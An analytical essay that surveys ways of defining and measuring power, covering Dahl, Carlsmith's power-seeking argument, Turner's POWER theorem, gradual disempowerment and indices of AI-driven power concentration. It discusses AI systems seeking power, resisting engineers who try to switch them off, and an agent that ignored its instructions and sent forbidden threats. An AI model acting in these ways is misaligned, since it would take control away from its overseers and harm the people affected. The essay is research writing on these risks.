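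Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare such systems to corporations. People started treating companies as actors because it was practical, since others were already negotiating with them and regulating them, not because they thought companies had souls. Markets don't count as actors because they have no identifiable point at which they make decisions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also stress how hard it is to remove a system once an organisation has redesigned its procedures around it. This is a good reason not to treat an off switch as proof of control. A hospital may be free to shut down its scheduling software, but if the wards could not run without it, the hospital will tolerate many bad schedules before doing so.

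The proposal is meant to correct a weakness in current law. Legislators have treated AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, and each comparison covers only part of what it does. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that regulators therefore tend to act only after design choices have spread through many institutions, and they want checks and balances among all four kinds of actor.

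But their criterion leaves out who controls the system, which makes it too broad. It would include a traffic light, since drivers arrange their behaviour around it, treat red as a decision and cannot override it. The comparison with corporations is also weaker than it seems. A company can own property, sign contracts and pay damages, which gives others a way to hold it to account. An AI system that wrongly freezes a customer's account has no assets to pay with, so the customer has to seek compensation from the bank. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not propose legal personhood for AI, but calling the system an actor could still make it easier for the bank to blame the software.

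On the opposing view, only the people behind a system have power. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, comes close to this when he writes that a person's relations with a bot are "thus far" reducible to relations with the people who steer the company or design or deploy the bot, though he adds that generative AI may change this. His statement that these relations are reducible is hard to reconcile with his claim that chatbots already exercise power over their users.

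Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, also gives an example that fits the owners-only view. American courts use a program called COMPAS to inform decisions about whom to detain before trial. The chief executive of Northpointe, which owns it, could tell engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness, and this could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, no individual could have done that without going through legislatures or courts. Calling COMPAS the powerful party would draw attention away from the person best placed to change it.

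Northpointe owns and designs the program, but judges decide how much weight to give its scores, and a state could stop using it. All of them can have power over the same defendant, because Dahl's definition does not require A to be the only one whose choices make a difference.

Dahl's comparison can also help decide whether a particular effect shows the power of the owners or of the system. An investigator can ask whether people would behave differently if the owners gave different instructions, and how long the change would take. If a new definition of fairness from Northpointe would alter detention decisions within a month, Northpointe has power over those decisions. The investigator can then hold the instructions fixed and ask whether the system could still have acted in a way that led people to do something else. COMPAS probably could not have, because it produces a score and does not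 choose among ways of affecting a judge. The agent that sent forbidden threats overnight could have, and better instructions alone would not have protected the customers, because the agent had already ignored the ones it had.

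## How does power over people differ from power to get things done without them?

Researchers who worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, usually use "power" differently from Dahl. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses it to mean whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money, energy, computing power and skilled labour. This is "power to", and Carlsmith suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has.

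Almost any goal is easier to reach with more options. Carlsmith therefore expects that an AI system that plans ahead and has a faulty goal will tend to seek power, whatever the goal is. He imagines a system that manages an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. The system does harm but is not seeking power, as it would be if it hacked into other computers to improve its planning or resisted engineers who tried to disconnect it. By Dahl's definition, whoever or whatever controls the grid already has power over the people in the town without electricity, because they have to change their plans.

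Gaining options can also mean taking them from someone else. Carlsmith describes a game of hide-and-seek in which the AI company OpenAI rewarded one team of programs only for staying out of sight. The hiders learned to lock away ramps they had no obvious use for, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. The hiders gained the ability to stay hidden by limiting what the seekers could do.

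### The best of several rooms

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave power to a mathematical definition, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation, and R is a possible goal, which assigns a reward to every situation. V* is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from s onwards if it always acted as well as possible for that goal. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, which lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting situation, which the agent did not choose, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. E averages over the goals the agent might have. POWER is therefore how well the agent could do from s, on average across those goals.

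Suppose an agent can enter one of several rooms and stay there. Each possible goal gives each room an independent reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the agent can reach only one room, its average reward over all goals is 0.5. If it can reach three, it can choose the best of them. Under one goal, the rooms might be worth 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, so the agent would get 0.9. Over all goals, the best of n rooms is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so three rooms give 0.75 and nine give 0.9. Each extra room raises the average by less than the one before.

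In this formula, other people are only part of the agent's surroundings. If a guard is blocking two of the three rooms, the agent can raise its POWER from 0.5 to 0.75 by bribing him or by tunnelling through the wall. Only the bribe shows power over the guard, because the tunnel doesn't change his behaviour.

POWER depends on which goals go into the average, just as M depends on which response the researcher counts. If every goal rewarded being switched off most highly, an agent would have the most POWER when switched off. But Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open and avoid being shut down. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost can do nothing more, so staying alive is best for most goals, even those unrelated to the usual score.

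Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that always act in the best possible way, which real AI systems seldom do. They also say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER will disempower others. The formula alone can't be used to predict this, because it measures only the agent's own POWER.

### An emperor, a founder and a farmer

John Wentworth's *Three Notions of “Power”* (2024) uses three people to show how varied power can be. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, dominated a vast empire. Yet foreign envoys who brought him gifts often went home with more valuable ones, so his dominance apparently gave him little bargaining power. Kevin Systrom co-founded Instagram, which had only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. He could buy a great deal but command hardly anyone. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, protected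 his wife and children from smallpox in 1774 by infecting them with cowpox, a much milder disease. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that same year, despite his authority and wealth.

Dahl's definition covers the emperor's orders and Systrom's money, but it leaves out most of what was impressive about Jesty, who succeeded because he knew something that almost nobody else did. No market could have supplied that knowledge, because few buyers could tell a real remedy from a fake.

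Wentworth thinks most people picture an AI takeover as a display of dominance. He regards dominance as an evolved habit that helps animals avoid damaging fights, and he expects very capable AI systems to rely more on trade and solving problems directly. One reader replied that dominance will remain crucial because defence, law and taxes rest on it. They also expected the need for insight like Jesty's to become less of an obstacle once intelligence is cheap.

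If AI does make such insight easy to get, land, factories and weapons may become the scarcer sources of power, and people keep those mainly through law and force.

### When AI gains power, who loses it?

Power over people always involves someone who is subject to it, whereas one agent can gain power to get things done without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, shows that one argument about AI uses "power" in both senses. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that one side's gain in power is another's loss, and that people will therefore lose power. But the reasons for expecting AI to seek power concern power to get things done, which AI systems could gain without people losing any.

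Even power over people need not disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He calls illegitimate power over someone "domination", and distinguishes it from "incapacitation", in which people can no longer build a decent life, and "disenfranchisement", in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

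AI systems with a lot of power to get things done might dominate people, either because human labour is useful to them or because people might switch them off. But Bales points out that this requires a "Goldilocks zone", since a system must be strong enough to control people, but if it is too strong, it may have nothing to gain from their work or fear from their anger. Even within the zone, force may not be the best method. Countries often do better by trading with their neighbours than by conquering them, and an AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

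People could also lose out without anyone controlling them. If AI systems took most of the world's land and energy, people might be unable to feed themselves, even if the systems never tried to influence what they did. Bales thinks the risk of this depends mainly on how far the systems' goals extend. A system asked to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute needs few resources, but one asked to make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more.

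Dahl's definition covers more of these cases than it appears to. Farmers who lose their water supply stop farming, so M is large even if nobody wanted them to stop. The hardest case is one in which AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and leave people most of the Earth. Daily life might go on as it would have without them, and M would then be close to zero, unless people would otherwise have settled the galaxy themselves. Bales would still call humanity largely disenfranchised, because it would have no say in most of what its civilisation became.

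Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become far more capable than people and have boundless goals, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative. His distinction is useful even to someone who finds those arguments convincing, because it shows that an AI system's growing abilities are not by themselves evidence that people are losing their own.

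### Bits of human power

To find out whether people are losing power, one has to measure theirs as well. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure based on how many different goals a person could attain:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

C(g) is the person's chance of attaining goal g if they try, reduced if it takes a long time, and the sum covers every goal they might have. Someone certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable outcomes. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with a 50% chance of attaining each of four outcomes they might want, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

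Unlike POWER, this measure allows for human mistakes. Someone facing thousands of options may choose badly so often that extra options reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham also combine individual scores into a total for the population:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum now covers people, and ξ determines how strongly the total penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, P falls to about −0.09, although the combined number of bits is the same. Giving the powerful person more power would never raise P above zero.

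Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to pursue this kind of total over the long run. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they suggested that this aim might be safer than maximising utility directly. They predict that a system with this aim would ask people to confirm important orders and usually let them pause it. But it would probably stop them from destroying it, because people would then permanently lose its help. It might also gain more power than the people it served, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand.

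The measure is about "power to", and Heitzig and Potham did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power. It could therefore show that the subjects of a dictatorship can attain few of their possible goals, but not that the dictator is the cause. Establishing that would require a comparison like Dahl's, between what the subjects can do and what they could have done if the dictator had acted differently.

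### The order to clear the square

The difference between power over people and power to get things done is clearest when machines replace the people a ruler or company depends on. Suppose a ruler orders soldiers to clear peaceful protesters from a square. If the soldiers obey, the chance that the square is cleared is 0.9. If they refuse, the chance is 0.1, because the ruler may find someone else to do it. The soldiers' power over that outcome is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Once armed robots can do the job, the chance is 0.9 whatever the soldiers do, so they have no power over it.

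The ruler's chance of clearing the square changes too. If the soldiers would have refused half the time, it rises from (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5 to 0.9. But his power over the soldiers has fallen. They would never have marched on the square unprompted, so his order used to raise the chance of their marching from 0 to 0.5. After he dismisses them, he has no soldiers to command.

The robots do give him more power over the protesters. If they would otherwise have stayed, he can now get them to leave with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The difference between power over people and power to get things done is clearer when an order isn't aimed at people. A ruler who wanted a canal through empty desert once had to get thousands of labourers to dig it. With digging machines, he is more likely to get the canal, but he may change almost nobody's behaviour in the process.

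*Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could bring about this change in many kinds of work at once. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone who runs something that large has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. A small group with enough AI workers would not have to, especially if it had better AI than everyone else. Strikes and uprisings would then be much less effective, because people would have no valuable work to withhold and could not match the group's weapons.

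*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it. Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people's interests, though imperfectly, partly because people vote and shop. But these systems also need human work to run, and Kulveit and colleagues think that need may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without human work.

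In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and with them people's influence over what companies produce. Governments would depend less on their citizens' taxes. Even a totalitarian state now needs people to staff its security forces. It can't antagonise them too much, and any of them may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government without these constraints to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or other resources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

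Competition would make the change hard to stop. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that did not, and a cautious country would fear falling behind its rivals. People might grow richer as this happened, which would make their loss of influence less obvious.

Some remedies could also make people more dependent. If a government supported everyone who had lost their job to AI, it would gain economic leverage over them. Someone who lives entirely on a state payment and can't find work has a very poor outside option, so the government could get that person to do a great deal by threatening to stop the payment. Automation can therefore first reduce a ruler's power over people, as they stop working for him, and later increase it, as they come to need his support.

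### Would people let it happen?

80,000 Hours acknowledges several reasons why power might stay widely distributed. AI may turn out to be less capable than expected, or competition may give everyone access to good models. Voters, journalists and most of today's powerful people would lose from extreme concentration of power, so they have reason to resist it. Someone planning a coup might also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on him. AI has improved so quickly that it would be unwise to count on it staying weak, and resistance seems a better hope.

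Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out meaningful resistance to society's slide towards catastrophe. He says they treat technology as the driving force and include only feedback that makes matters worse. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decline to walk through.

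Kulveit and colleagues give this possibility some attention. They ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would weaken the people trying to resist. They also propose measures such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions.

Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages of automation. Workers and soldiers keep their leverage until the machines are ready, and they can use it to influence how their employers introduce the machines. A union can strike over automation before it happens, but a strike afterwards may cost the company nothing. The objection is therefore a reason to expect conflict, and perhaps better terms, but it is less reassuring about a society in which people have already become unnecessary.

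The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for hope. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so elections and courts can evidently survive a large source of income that doesn't come from taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so we can't tell from its history whether democracy would survive if the state needed none of them.

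A ruler with robots would still depend on engineers to repair them, suppliers to provide chips, and whoever trains the software, since they may be able to change what it does. In 2026 the Department of War found it awkward to depend on a single supplier of advanced AI. Developers could also train military systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would once again lower the ruler's chance of clearing the square. The people who trained the machines would then hold part of the power that soldiers used to have. That would give some protection against the ruler, but these people are a much smaller group than an army and easier to bribe, threaten or replace.

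### Measuring power in both directions

A defender of Dahl's definition can reply that it seems to miss the effects of automation only because people apply it in one direction. The ruler has power over the soldiers, but they also have power over him. Emerson made the same point about dependence, and Dahl's revised definition allows for a ruler who anticipates the soldiers' refusal.

Suppose the ruler would hold back from ordering an attack on the protesters with a probability of 0.9 if he expected the soldiers to refuse, and 0.3 if he expected them to obey. The soldiers' power over his decision is the difference, 0.6. If he can use robots instead, he holds back with a probability of 0.3 whatever the soldiers want, so their power over him is zero. A researcher who measured the soldiers' power over the ruler, as well as his power over them, would therefore detect the loss. The same method works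 for employees who might resign and customers who might boycott a company.

This reply is largely right, but a researcher would find it hard to apply. One soldier's refusal would have made little difference even before the robots arrived, so the researcher can see the loss only by treating the soldiers as a group. In a stable democracy, recent rulers may never have thought of ordering an attack, so the records may contain no evidence of the army's power to refuse. Protests and elections could continue as usual while that power disappeared. To notice the loss, the researcher would have to estimate what the ruler would do in circumstances that have not arisen.

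A fall in people's power over a ruler also doesn't show what has happened to the ruler's own power. Soldiers could lose all influence over whether a government attacks protesters because it has replaced them with robots, or because it has disbanded the army and has no means of attacking anyone. In both cases, the soldiers' M is zero and the government has no soldiers to command. Dahl's definition can still distinguish the two governments by what each could do to its protesters. But there may be no B whose behaviour would show whether a government could dig a canal or build weapons without anyone's help, and an observer then has to measure that power directly.

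## How could one tell whether AI is concentrating power?

Most people who try to answer this question count things that companies own, sell or attract. For example, they estimate the world's stock of AI chips or the number of chatbot users, and then calculate the share held by the largest few companies. Such counts are popular because companies publish enough about their sales and data centres to allow reasonable estimates. But these counts describe the bases of power, whereas concentration of power means that a few actors hold much power over many people.

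### Chips, computing capacity and users

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owns the most, with about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* claims that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the total. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, because it would leave less than 5 per cent for Meta and Oracle together, although Meta is one of the main owners.

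The companies that own computing capacity are often not the ones that use it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts capacity rented by an AI developer as belonging to the cloud company. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity each company uses, and puts OpenAI first at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of 1.74 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Google DeepMind comes second with 1.58 million, but its true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

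Neither ranking shows whether owners have power over the developers who rent from them. Google could in principle refuse to renew Anthropic's contract and use the chips for its own models. How much Google could demand by threatening this depends on how quickly Anthropic could get the same capacity elsewhere.

The number of users seems closer to power over people. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of the users of AI assistants at the end of May 2026, Google's Gemini 27.7 per cent and Claude 10.3 per cent. These user shares came from the market research firm Sensor Tower. The ranking changes if one counts time. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the time people spent in assistant apps in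 early 2026. Claude is not among the three, though many people use it through its website.

### One number for a whole market

Competition authorities usually summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one company's share of the market. If the shares are fractions, the index is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many tiny companies. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so one company with 50 per cent adds 0.25, while five companies with 10 per cent each together add only 0.05. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* uses percentages, which makes a monopoly 10,000, and treats any market above 1,800 (0.18 in fractions) as highly concentrated. If a merger in such a market raises the index by more than 100 points, the authorities presume that it is harmful, but the companies can rebut this.

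The squares of the three largest shares in Tech Newsday's figures add up to about 0.30 (0.464² + 0.277² + 0.103²), and the remaining 15.6 per cent of the market can add at most 0.02. The market for assistants is therefore highly concentrated by the American standard. A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, would raise the index by 0.096.

The result depends heavily on what one counts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculated the index from business relationships between companies, such as partnerships and supply agreements, instead of sales. Its index values are very low, yet it found that the top 10 per cent of companies and other organisations account for about 80 per cent of the total strength of these relationships. It also found that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026, even as more organisations entered the industry.

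| What one counts | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips by value, early 2026 | NVIDIA, 83% | At least 0.69 |
| Users of AI assistants, May 2026 | ChatGPT, 46% | 0.30 to 0.33 |
| Computing capacity used by five leading developers, December 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | 0.22 |
| Business relationships in computing and hardware | – | 0.054 |
| Business relationships among model companies | – | 0.036 |
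| Business relationships in data | – | 0.026 |

An index of 0.054 is what 18 or 19 equal companies would produce, so it poorly describes an industry where one company makes most of the money from chips. The third row also depends on how the market is defined. It compares the five developers only with one another, but Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories probably don't use most of the world's AI computing capacity. If the market were all AI computing, the same five companies would contribute less than 0.06 to the index.

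The index can also stay almost the same while a market changes. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app, compared with 662 million in Sensor Tower's data for May. Using Google's figure shrinks ChatGPT's lead over Gemini from about 19 percentage points to 6, but moves the index only from 0.30 to 0.31. ChatGPT's share falls and Gemini's rises, so the changes in their squared shares nearly cancel out.

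Market shares, even if measured perfectly, would be a poor guide to power over people. Suppose two companies divide the market for chatbots 60:40, and two others divide the market for hospital records systems in the same way. The concentration index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 in both markets, but only the leading records company has much power over its customers. A user who dislikes a demand from the leading chatbot company can move to its rival in ten minutes, so the company can't get its users to do anything they would find more troublesome than switching. A hospital would have to spend $2 million to change its records system, so it will put up with a great deal more.

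*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) adds that the index leaves out an actor's position in a network and the coalitions it can join. In Riker's example, three voters have 50, 49 and 1 votes. The index is 0.49, and nearly all of it comes from the two largest voters, although the voter with one vote is decisive as often as the voter with 49. A small supplier of a part that every chip factory needs may be in a similar position.

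### Degree, scope and concentration

Lazar suggests measuring power along three dimensions instead. The *degree* of A's power over B is how large and reliable an effect A can have on B. Its *scope* is how much of B's life or how many of B's choices A can affect. *Concentration* also depends on how many people A can affect. A company that chooses which advertisements a billion people see has power over many people, but perhaps only to a slight degree and within a narrow scope. A prison governor has power over almost everything a few hundred people do.

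Lazar describes AI as a "force multiplier" that increases all three. One of his examples is a car lease with software that disables the car as soon as the driver misses a payment. Suppose losing the car would cost the driver $1,000. If the lender used to repossess the car in only 30 per cent of cases, missing a payment had an expected cost of $300. With the software, it costs $1,000, although the penalty is no harsher.

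This gives lenders more power over drivers. It doesn't necessarily concentrate power among lenders, because a hundred small lenders could all install the same software and keep their market shares. Anyone asking whether AI is concentrating power has to separate these two changes. An index of market shares would not show the tougher enforcement or its effect on drivers.

Small effects on individuals can also add up. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which A can influence each voter by a fraction of a per cent. Suppose a million voters are split equally between two candidates. If a company persuades 5,000 of them to switch from the first candidate to the second, the second wins by 505,000 votes to 495,000. The margin is twice the number of people who switched, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and adds it to the other.

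The company's M over a typical opponent of its candidate is 5,000/500,000 = 0.01, but its M over the result can be far larger. If the electorate would otherwise have been evenly split and nothing else could change the result, the company raises the candidate's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1, so M is 0.5. In a real election, other events also change the margin. If those changes have a standard deviation of about 20,000 votes, the chance of winning rises from 0.5 to about 0.69, so M is 0.19. If the electorate was instead split 55:45, the margin is 100,000 votes and the same influence almost certainly does not change the result.

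A company's power over an election depends partly on how close the election is, which the company doesn't control. It also depends on concentration. A company that could move 5,000 votes could decide to do so without asking anyone. Five thousand volunteers who each win over one neighbour would have the same combined effect, but they would all have to want the same candidate, and none of them could decide the result alone. It is uncertain whether any AI company could move that many votes, since most experiments on persuasion have measured opinions rather than votes.

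### The AI Power Disparity Index

A proposal from 2025 for an AI Power Disparity Index would combine Dahl's dimensions of power with Harsanyi's costs. Its designers regard power as a relationship between two actors, so assessors would begin with pairs. For each pair, they would describe A's power over B with a vector, which here just means a list of separate entries:

(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

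"Degree" is Dahl's amount of power, M. The number of Bs that A can influence accounts for domain. Assessors would make a second list for B's power over A.

The designers suggest starting with four groups of actors: academia, civil society (the public and its organisations), the technology sector and government. A final version might divide the technology sector into about ten companies, because a start-up has little in common with Microsoft. AI systems are not on the list, although Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would include them. Any influence that an AI system had beyond its owner's control would either be counted in the index as the owner's or be left out.

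The table below fills in one pair with invented figures: a technology company and a university laboratory that studies AI.

| | Company over laboratory | Laboratory over company |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Chips and money | Scientific reputation, and graduates the company wants to hire |
| Means | Giving free computing time, which it can withdraw | Testing the company's models and publishing the results |
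| Scope and degree | Studying a topic the company prefers: 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | Fixing a flaw in a model: 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| | Shelving a critical paper: 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | |
| Cost to the one who acts | $100,000 of computing time | Six months' work |
| Cost to the other of refusing | Buying computing time elsewhere for $300,000 | Bad publicity |

This is much more informative than the company's market share. It shows what the laboratory might do differently because of the company, and which change would reduce the company's power over it. For example, if a public computing centre offered the same capacity for free, refusing would no longer cost the laboratory $300,000.

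The proposal still needs some changes. It describes B's cost in one place as the cost of refusing and in another as the cost of complying, which is different. A laboratory may find it very easy to change its topic but very damaging to lose its computing time. The index also uses Dahl's later definition, so a company would get no score for unintentionally making people resign through its chatbot.

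Nobody knows most of the figures that the lists require, so the designers recommend asking experts through the Delphi method. Participants answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, until the answers settle. Anonymity is especially useful here because some participants have power over others. A campaigner from a small charity might not contradict a famous scientist from a large company in open discussion. The experts would also choose the indicators, the data sources and the actors to include.

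Researchers have already used this method to study AI. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that centralisation of power was among the five kinds of AI risk likely to do the most severe harm over the next five years. This is good evidence that experts are worried, but it doesn't measure how concentrated power is. A panel for the index would have to avoid scoring power as high simply because its members feared it.

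The Power Disparity Index does not appear to have gone beyond the design stage. The proposal contains no scores. A standard handbook on such indices recommends ten steps, and the proposal covers only the first, developing a theoretical framework.

### Does the index survive Dahl's warning?

Dahl warned that different kinds of power have no common scale. The designers accept this and consider it futile to seek a single figure for a company's total power over everyone. But they still want an aggregate measure that policymakers can follow from year to year, as they follow the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

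Suppose the next year the company's degree of power over the laboratory's choice of topic rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while its power to get critical papers shelved falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Whether its power has grown overall depends on how much weight we give each.

| Weights | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Choice of topic counts double | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Critical papers count double | 0.33 | 0.27 |

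Experts could agree on the weights, but their agreement would express a view about whether academic freedom matters more in choosing topics or in publishing criticism, not a discovery about the company. This example involves only two responses by one laboratory, whereas an index for all of AI would have to weigh research topics against election results.

The designers plan to publish a profile of each actor, separate figures for each pair, and a written explanation. Dahl's objection doesn't apply to the figures for each pair, because they don't require adding unlike things. Readers could follow each of these figures over time, and they would be worth having even if nobody calculated a total. Anyone who does publish a total should also give the results under several sets of weights, as in the table, so that readers can see whether the trend depends on the weights.

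### When does concentration become extreme?

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, draws on Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Concentration is extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, they use it to do so, and the result becomes so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

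They list several ways of meeting each condition. A company might gain power gradually by staying ahead of its rivals, or almost instantly by stealing a more advanced model. A ruler's position might become entrenched because loyal AI systems replace the generals and officials who could have removed him, or because a society can no longer function without the systems he controls.

This definition excludes much of what people call concentration of power. NVIDIA's share of the chip market may give it great power, but the company has not severely disempowered most of humanity. Such a strict standard is useful for deciding which dangers deserve the most attention, but much less useful for assessing what is happening now. "Severely" has no threshold, and by the time an assessor could confirm that nobody can reverse the situation, it would be too late for the finding to help. An assessor would need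 to track each condition separately, long before all three were met.

Stead and Hobbs also write that power does harm only when it is exercised in a way that disempowers people. Republican philosophers would disagree, because they think a master who never interferes still makes his slave unfree. The republican view seems safer for early warning, because a company that could shut down a country's hospitals deserves attention before it threatens to do so.

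One can also watch the checks on powerful people. Some of these checks are formal, such as laws and elections. Others exist because money, weapons and the ability to earn a living are spread among many people, who can resist. There are softer checks too, since people can find out what is going on, and the truth is often more convincing than lies.

In Dahl's terms, each check is somebody else's power over the person who might otherwise take control. One could in principle measure a court's M over a government by how much more likely the government is to drop an unlawful plan if the court rules against it. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, for example, a court in California prevented the government from enforcing its wider boycott.

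Checks on power depend on one another. A government that controls what voters read is more likely to win the next election, and a court ruling has less effect if everyone with weapons ignores it. An assessor who studied elections, courts and news separately might find modest damage to each and miss how much weaker they had become together.

This approach can also detect a change that measures of concentration would miss. Suppose people lost most of their influence to millions of AI systems that had different goals and were not very powerful individually. Power would have moved away from people without becoming concentrated, and a measure such as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index might even fall. This is a reason to measure how much power ordinary people still have, as well as how unequally the rest is divided.

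### One company, two definitions

Dahl's definition and Stead and Hobbs's can lead to different conclusions about the same company. Imagine one that runs the most popular AI assistant in a country with 10 million adults, 4 million of whom use it. Over five years, three things happen.

The company trains the assistant to be pleasant to spend time with, and people who use it go out less. Their chance of attending a local political meeting in a given year falls from 0.10 to 0.07, so 120,000 fewer people attend one. Nobody at the company intended this or knows about it.

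Meanwhile, AI agents replace 9,000 of the company's 10,000 engineers. The engineers had twice refused to build a product they considered dangerous, and the company can now build it without them.

Finally, the company tells the government that it will withdraw its software from public hospitals unless ministers abandon a bill on AI safety, and the ministers abandon it.

| Change | Power over others (Dahl) | Ability to secure favoured outcomes (Stead and Hobbs) |
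|---|---|---|
| Fewer people attend meetings | Rises | No change while the company is unaware |
| Agents replace engineers | Falls over its own staff | Rises |
| Ministers abandon the bill | Rises | Rises |

The effect on meetings would become power in Stead and Hobbs's sense if the company discovered it and could produce it at will. An assessor who used only their definition would probably not look for the effect until then, by which time 120,000 people would already have stopped attending. Using Dahl's definition, an assessor can count the replacement of engineers as a loss of the engineers' power over the company, but only if they think to measure power in that direction.

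By Stead and Hobbs's stricter standard, none of these changes is extreme. Most adults still have their votes and incomes, users can choose another assistant, and the government could replace the hospital software in a year or two. If it couldn't, the third change would start to look like entrenchment.

### What an assessor would need to measure

To show that AI is concentrating power, researchers would have to compare how power is distributed now with how it would have been distributed without AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were enormous before chatbots were widely used, so their growing share of computing capacity might partly reflect advantages they already had. Nobody can observe the whole world without AI, but researchers could compare similar government agencies, companies or regions that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late, using the same measures each year.

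The most direct measure is how far each company can change what people do, known as its performative power. For assistants and search engines, regulators could require companies to share the results of their own randomised experiments, which give a lower bound on this power. Regulators should measure the same behaviours every time, since a company that can redirect clicks may have little influence over votes.

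One would also need to know how hard it would be for people to leave a supplier. A hospital could test this by moving one department to another supplier and recording how long it took and what went wrong. This would be more reliable than asking managers, who may be too optimistic. AI developers that rent computing capacity could run similar tests. The results would help distinguish the two markets with an index of 0.52.

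Measuring the scope of a company's power requires information about the same people across several markets. Google owns about a quarter of AI computing capacity. It also runs the Gemini app and AI Mode in its search engine, which by Google's count has more than a billion monthly users. Separate market shares don't show how many people rely on the company for search, advice and work software together. Those people may find it hard to leave all these services, even if they could easily leave any one of them.

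To measure how much a company or government can do without other people, an assessor could list its essential tasks and estimate how many would continue if the staff refused to do them. A tax office where a strike stops all audits depends on its staff far more than one where software would continue the audits. *PowerBench* instead measures how much language models help users who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on who asks and in what language. If models gave officials help that they refused to citizens, AI could widen the gap in power between the two groups even if both had equal access to it.

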